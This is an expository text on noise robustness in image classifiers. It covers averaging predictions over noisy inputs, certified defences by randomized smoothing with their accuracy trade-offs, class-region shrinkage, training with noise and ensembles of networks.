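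The correlation between accuracy and robustness across models depends partly on how robustness is measured. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a benchmark of 14 corruptions in which the two were only weakly correlated for models that combine images and text. If robustness is measured by the loss of accuracy, clean and noisy accuracy could still be strongly correlated. Suppose that clean accuracy varies between models with a standard deviation of 5 points, and that the loss under noise varies independently with the same standard deviation. The correlation between clean accuracy and the loss is then zero, but the correlation between clean and noisy accuracy is 0.71, because noisy accuracy is clean accuracy minus the loss.

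The correlation between clean and noisy accuracy can disappear among training methods for a single kind of network. *Diverse Gaussian Noise Consistency Regularization* compares nine methods and combinations of methods, and on CIFAR-10 the correlation between their clean accuracy and accuracy under Gaussian noise is about −0.17. On all three of the paper's data sets, the method with the highest clean accuracy was not the one with the highest noisy accuracy.

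| Data set | Highest clean accuracy | Same method under noise | Highest accuracy under noise | Same method on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9 | 80.2 | 91.1 | 93.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.4 | 47.8 | 68.6 | 72.8 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 60.4 | 28.8 | 39.9 | 56.0 |

Choosing the method that is most accurate under noise lowers clean accuracy by 1.3 points on CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, and by 3.6 and 4.4 points on the two harder tasks. More classes probably require finer distinctions, which noise is more likely to hide. But the nine methods differ in much more than their use of noise, so smaller drops in clean accuracy may be possible.

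A method for large multimodal models, which answer questions about images, has a smaller loss of accuracy on clean images. *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) adds a training task in which the model has to denoise its internal representation of the image. This improved results under severe noise, blur, weather effects and digital corruption on all 11 benchmarks for both models in the main tests. The score on clean images fell slightly on one benchmark, MME.

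## Averaging predictions over noisy copies of an input

Averaging combines a trained model's outputs on several noisy copies of each input, without changing the model. In regression, this reduces one term of the exact split of the test error. In classification, a majority vote over the copies also gives a guarantee against adversarial perturbations, but it usually lowers clean accuracy somewhat.

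### What averaging does to each term

Take a clean input $x$, make $K$ copies with independent noise, and average the model's $K$ outputs. The average has the same mean as a single output, $f_\sigma(x)$, but its variance is $K$ times smaller. The expected error becomes

$$R_0 + 2E\big[(f-y)(f_\sigma - f)\big] + E\,(f_\sigma - f)^2 + \frac1K\,E\,\mathrm{Var}_\delta f(x+\delta).$$

Increasing the number of copies, $K$, reduces the noise variance but not the smoothing shift, so the error approaches that of the smoothed model rather than the clean error. For the perfect sine-wave model at $k\sigma = 2$, the error is 0.865 with one noisy copy, 0.423 with ten and 0.374 with an unlimited number. A single run on the clean input has zero error.

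Averaging does not remove noise that is already in the test input, because every copy contains the same draw of it. Suppose the thermometer in the heating example has noise with $\sigma = 0.5$, which adds 1 to the squared error. Averaging the predictions over ten copies of the reading, each with further noise of the same strength, adds another 0.1, so the prediction is slightly worse than it would be without the copies.

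The added noise can help a curved model, but only because smoothing changes the model. For the sine wave, averaging over many copies with further noise of the same level shrinks the output to the best amplitude for that noise level. At $k\sigma = 1$, multiplying the original output by 0.61 has the same effect and needs only one run of the model.

Repeated measurements are different because each has its own noise. Averaging the measurements before giving them to the model is often better than averaging the model's outputs, since it lowers the noise level to $\sigma/\sqrt K$ and so reduces the shift as well as the variance. With ten measurements at $k\sigma = 2$, the perfect sine-wave model has an error of 0.181 if the measurements are averaged first and 0.423 if its outputs are averaged.

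### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turned averaging into a defence with a proof. Their smoothed classifier returns the class that a base network predicts most often when Gaussian noise is added to the input. The procedure for one image is:

1. Run the network on 100 noisy copies and note the most common class.
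2. Run it on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many get that class.
3. From the count, compute a lower limit $p$ on the class's true vote share, with at most a 0.1 per cent chance that the true share is below it.
4. If $p$ is above one half, return the class and the certified radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. Otherwise abstain.

No perturbation shorter than the certified radius can change the majority class. To see why, suppose an adversary moves the input by a vector $v$ of length $r$. The noise is then centred on $x + v$ instead of $x$, which multiplies its density at each point $z$ by

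$$\exp\left(\frac{2\,v\cdot(z-x) - r^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

This factor depends only on how far $z$ lies in the direction of $v$, and it is smallest on the side away from $v$. Among all regions that hold a share $p$ of the original noise, the one that loses most is therefore a half-space on that side, with a flat boundary perpendicular to $v$. The boundary is $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from $x$, so after the move the class still has a share of

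$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - r/\sigma\big),$$

which stays above one half as long as $r < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. Every other shape of region keeps at least this much.

A vote share of 84 per cent gives a radius of $\sigma$, and 97.7 per cent gives $2\sigma$. The winning class is guaranteed to stay the same within that radius for any base classifier, because a flat boundary is the worst case. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from the vote shares alone. Ford and colleagues used the same formula to estimate the distance from an image to a network's nearest error, which works only if the network's boundary is roughly flat.

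Using more noisy copies makes the estimate of the vote share more precise but does not change the share itself, just as averaging more outputs does not change $f_\sigma$. The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, $p$ is only 0.99993 and the radius is $3.8\,\sigma$, so certifying large perturbations requires strong noise.

Certification took 110 seconds per ImageNet image on the hardware of the time. Prediction alone took 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies and $\sigma = 0.25$. It was right on 65 per cent of images and abstained on 12 per cent. Most of those abstentions were on images that the smoothed classifier would have got wrong.

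### Clean accuracy in 2019 and 2025

Cohen and colleagues trained each base network with the same noise level as in the vote. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 83 per cent at $\sigma = 0.12$ and fell steadily as the noise increased. But stronger noise allowed larger certified radii. The share of images for which the vote was both correct and certified at a radius of 1 rose from zero at $\sigma = 0.25$ to 22 per cent at $\sigma = 1$.

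*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports higher clean accuracy for denoised smoothing. In this method, a pretrained diffusion model cleans each noisy copy, and a large pretrained classifier then predicts its label, which counts as one vote.

| Data set | Noise level | Clean accuracy, Cohen and colleagues | Clean accuracy, denoised smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 77 | 86.6 |
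| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 66 | 73.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 47 | 48.0 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 67 | not given |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 57 | 74.4 |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 44 | 56.0 |

Some of the improvement must come from the networks. The newer ImageNet system has a denoiser with 552 million parameters and a classifier with 305 million, whereas the 2019 base network was a ResNet-50. The 2019 ImageNet figures also come from only 500 images, so they are uncertain by about 2 points.

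There was almost no improvement on CIFAR-10 at $\sigma = 1$. These images are only 32 pixels wide, so strong noise hides much of their content. Larger images have more pixels to average the noise over. The denoiser may be another reason. According to *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), diffusion models misestimate the noise more as $\sigma$ rises, so the classifier receives images unlike those it was trained on.

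Sun and colleagues' own method chooses $\sigma$ separately for each image. They proved that the certificate remains valid if the chosen level is constant throughout the certified radius. A second smoothed network picks the level and certifies a radius within which its choice stays the same. The final radius is the smaller of this one and the classifier's. On CIFAR-10, choosing among 0.25, 0.5 and 1 gave a clean accuracy of 70.5 per cent, 22.5 points above the fixed level of 1. Certified accuracy at a radius of 2 was also higher, at 6.7 per cent against 4.9, although Sun and colleagues had fine-tuned the classifier for their method. The fixed level of 0.25 still had much better clean accuracy. On ImageNet, choosing between 0.5 and 1 gave a clean accuracy of 74.0 per cent, almost the same as the fixed level of 0.5, and certified 17 per cent of images at a radius of 2, where that fixed level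 certified none.

The basic method is still in use. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) tests it as one of several certified defences, with $\sigma = 0.25$ and 10,000 copies per CIFAR-10 image. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) makes certification nearly ten times faster by using a local linear approximation of the network. A linear approximation has no smoothing shift, so this faster method presumably works best where the network is close to linear.

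### Regions that shrink and disappear

Averaging the noisy copies pixel by pixel would recover the clean image, so the loss of clean accuracy is not due to missing information. Voting loses accuracy because the network classifies each copy separately, and a class wins only if the network predicts it for most of the noisy copies.

Cohen and colleagues proved that smoothing does not change a two-class linear classifier, because more than half of the noise always falls on the input's own side of a flat boundary. A class that occupies a narrow region is more vulnerable to smoothing. Suppose the input has one coordinate, class A lies between −1 and 1, class B lies everywhere else, and the base classifier is perfect.

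| Noise level | Vote share of A at the centre | Inputs the vote assigns to A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95.4% | −1.00 to 1.00 |
| 1.0 | 68.3% | −0.93 to 0.93 |
| 1.4 | 52.5% | −0.48 to 0.48 |
| 1.5 | 49.5% | none |

Once $\sigma$ reaches about 1.48 times the half-width of class A's region, the smoothed classifier predicts B everywhere. It therefore gets every input in A wrong, although the base classifier gets them all right. It is also perfectly robust, but the certified radius can greatly understate this. At $\sigma = 1.5$, B has 50.5 per cent of the vote at the centre of the region, which gives a certified radius of only 0.02.

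*Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko et al., 2021) proved that any bounded region shrinks and then vanishes as $\sigma$ grows, and that it vanishes at a smaller $\sigma$ in higher dimensions. A ball of radius 1 vanishes at $\sigma = 0.651$ in 3 dimensions and at 0.141 in 50. This happens because the noise vector has length about $\sigma\sqrt d$, and once that exceeds the ball's radius, most noisy copies of even the central point fall outside the ball. For CIFAR-10, a ball of radius 5 would vanish at $\sigma \approx 0.09$.

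Real networks do better than that, so their class regions cannot be small balls. All images with pixel values between 0 and 1 lie within $\tfrac12\sqrt d$ of mid-grey, and a region that extended no further would vanish at about $\sigma = 0.5$. Cohen and colleagues' network classified 47 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly at $\sigma = 1$, so the regions for those images must extend well beyond the range of real pixel values, presumably because the noisy training images did too.

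Unbounded regions can also shrink. If class A occupies the quarter-plane where both coordinates are positive, only a quarter of the noisy copies of the corner point fall inside it. Along the diagonal, A wins the vote only where both coordinates exceed $0.545\,\sigma$, so the boundary there moves inward by $0.77\,\sigma$. Mohapatra and colleagues proved that this distance is proportional to $\sigma$ for cone-shaped regions. With two classes, any region that fits inside such a cone shrinks when $\sigma$ is large enough.

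### Unequal losses between classes

If some classes occupy more compact regions than others, the compact ones should lose more accuracy. Mohapatra and colleagues measured each class's accuracy on CIFAR-10, using the same noise level in training and in the vote.

| Noise level | Lowest class accuracy | Highest class accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67.8 | 93.4 |
| 0.25 | 55.4 | 89.2 |
| 0.5 | 42.4 | 81.9 |
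| 1.0 | 20.8 | 72.8 |

In one set of results at $\sigma = 1$, the vote was right for 22 per cent of cats and 68 per cent of ships, a gap that overall accuracy does not show. Training on 10 or 25 noisy copies of each image instead of one raised the lowest per-class accuracy at every noise level, but using 50 lowered it in most cases.

The gap is real, but its cause is less certain. Shrinking regions would produce it, but so would noise that hides the details distinguishing cats from dogs while leaving a ship's outline visible, and the experiments do not separate the two explanations. The accuracy losses were far more extreme for networks trained without noise. At $\sigma = 0.5$, at least three quarters of the CIFAR-10 classes had zero accuracy, while one class had 98 per cent. These networks probably give most noisy images the same label, which is a different problem from gradual shrinkage.

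### Labels that the vote cannot reproduce

In *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses*, Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020) studied how the accuracy loss depends on the training data. They analysed a simpler rule than a trained network. For each input, the rule weights every training point's label by the noise density at that point's distance from the input, then picks the label with the largest total weight. They proved that above a critical noise level, the rule cannot reproduce some ways of labelling the training points.

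The critical level is where the other training points together outweigh some point's vote for itself. Take three points on a line, one unit apart, with Gaussian noise. The middle point gives itself a weight of 1, and each neighbour gives it $e^{-1/(2\sigma^2)}$. If both neighbours have the opposite label, they win when

$$2e^{-1/(2\sigma^2)} > 1,$$

which happens above $\sigma \approx 0.85$. Of the eight possible labellings, the two in which the middle point differs from both neighbours are then out of reach. Above $\sigma \approx 1.25$ the end points are outvoted too, and the rule can only give all three points the same label.

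This lowers accuracy only if the true labels are among those lost. Otherwise, ruling out other labellings can help, because the model needs fewer examples to find the right one. When Gao and colleagues trained networks on randomly labelled images, stronger noise brought training accuracy closer to test accuracy, which is consistent with the theory. The proof covers only the weighted vote, which Gao and colleagues call a proxy for randomized smoothing. A neural network does not have to follow that rule, so the critical level does not predict where a network's accuracy will start to fall.

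### When training noise helps the vote

In practice, randomized smoothing works badly unless the base network has trained on noisy images. Pal and Sulam (2023), in *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing*, showed that this does not hold for every data distribution. Their explanation depends on the interference distance, informally the average distance between the separate regions that belong to one class, though their theorems use the smallest or largest such distance.

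A one-dimensional example, similar to theirs, shows how training noise can help. Suppose class 1 occupies the intervals from 0 to 1 and from 1.2 to 2.2, and everything else is class 0. The vote uses noise spread evenly over 2.1 units in each direction, a range of 4.2. Class 1 has a total length of 2, so it never gets more than $2/4.2$, or about 48 per cent, of the vote. The smoothed classifier therefore outputs 0 everywhere and misclassifies all of class 1.

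Suppose the base classifier is now trained with noise spread over 0.25 units in each direction, on inputs that are evenly spread along the line. In the middle of the gap, 60 per cent of the noisy training inputs come from class 1, so the classifier learns to label the gap as 1. The two intervals merge into one of length 2.2, which gets up to $2.2/4.2 = 52$ per cent of the vote. The smoothed classifier now predicts 1 from 0 to 2.2 and is wrong only in the gap, which has length 0.2. Training noise has made the base classifier slightly less accurate but the smoothed classifier much more accurate.

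If the gap were wider than 0.25, this training noise could not fill its middle and the intervals would not merge. In higher dimensions, training noise can then raise the smoothed classifier's clean error. Pal and Sulam constructed ball-shaped regions that are far apart compared with the noise. Training with noise shrinks each ball and the vote shrinks it again, so for these distributions the smoothed classifier has its lowest clean error with no training noise.

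Pal and Sulam then trained networks on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 with many combinations of training and voting noise. Some training noise always helped, and the best training level was not necessarily the level used in the vote. They take this as a sign that real classes consist of regions packed closely together. Cohen and colleagues had already given a simpler explanation. In high dimensions, clean and noisy images hardly overlap, so a network trained only on clean images has no reason to classify noisy ones correctly. Pal and Sulam's theory avoids this problem by assuming that the base classifier has learned the best possible rule everywhere.

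### Averaging several networks

Noisy copies of the input reduce the uncertainty in a vote share, whereas averaging several networks can raise the share itself. Horváth and colleagues trained networks that differed only in their random seeds, averaged their class scores on each noisy copy, and let the combined scores decide that copy's vote. With $M$ networks, the variance of the margin is

$$\frac{1 + \zeta(M-1)}{M}$$

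times that of one network, where $\zeta$ is the correlation between different networks. The formula applies separately to the variance from input noise and to the variance from random differences in training, each with its own $\zeta$. As $M$ grows the ratio approaches $\zeta$, so the networks help most when their responses to the same noise differ.

For two classes and a Gaussian margin with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the vote share is $\Phi(m/s)$, so the certified radius is $\sigma m/s$. Suppose one network has $m/s = 1$, and ten such networks have a correlation of 0.5 in their response to input noise. Averaging them reduces the noise variance to 55 per cent of one network's, which raises the vote share from 84 to 91 per cent and the radius by 35 per cent. In an example Horváth and colleagues calculated from measured variances, using 50 networks increased the expected certified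 radius by 191 per cent, while giving one network 50 times as many noisy copies increased it by only 28 per cent.

On CIFAR-10 at $\sigma = 0.5$, using ten noise-trained networks instead of one raised the average certified radius from 0.535 to 0.648, and certified accuracy at a radius of 1 from 22.0 to 29.8 per cent. Clean accuracy rose less, from 65.8 to 69.0 per cent on a test of 500 images. When the networks were trained on adversarial examples instead, the radius rose slightly but clean accuracy did not improve (52.6 per cent with one network and 52.4 with ten).

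The formula for the vote share predicts the smaller gain in clean accuracy. Averaging similar networks reduces the spread of the margin but does not change its mean, which includes the smoothing shift. The majority class therefore usually stays the same, whether it is right or wrong.
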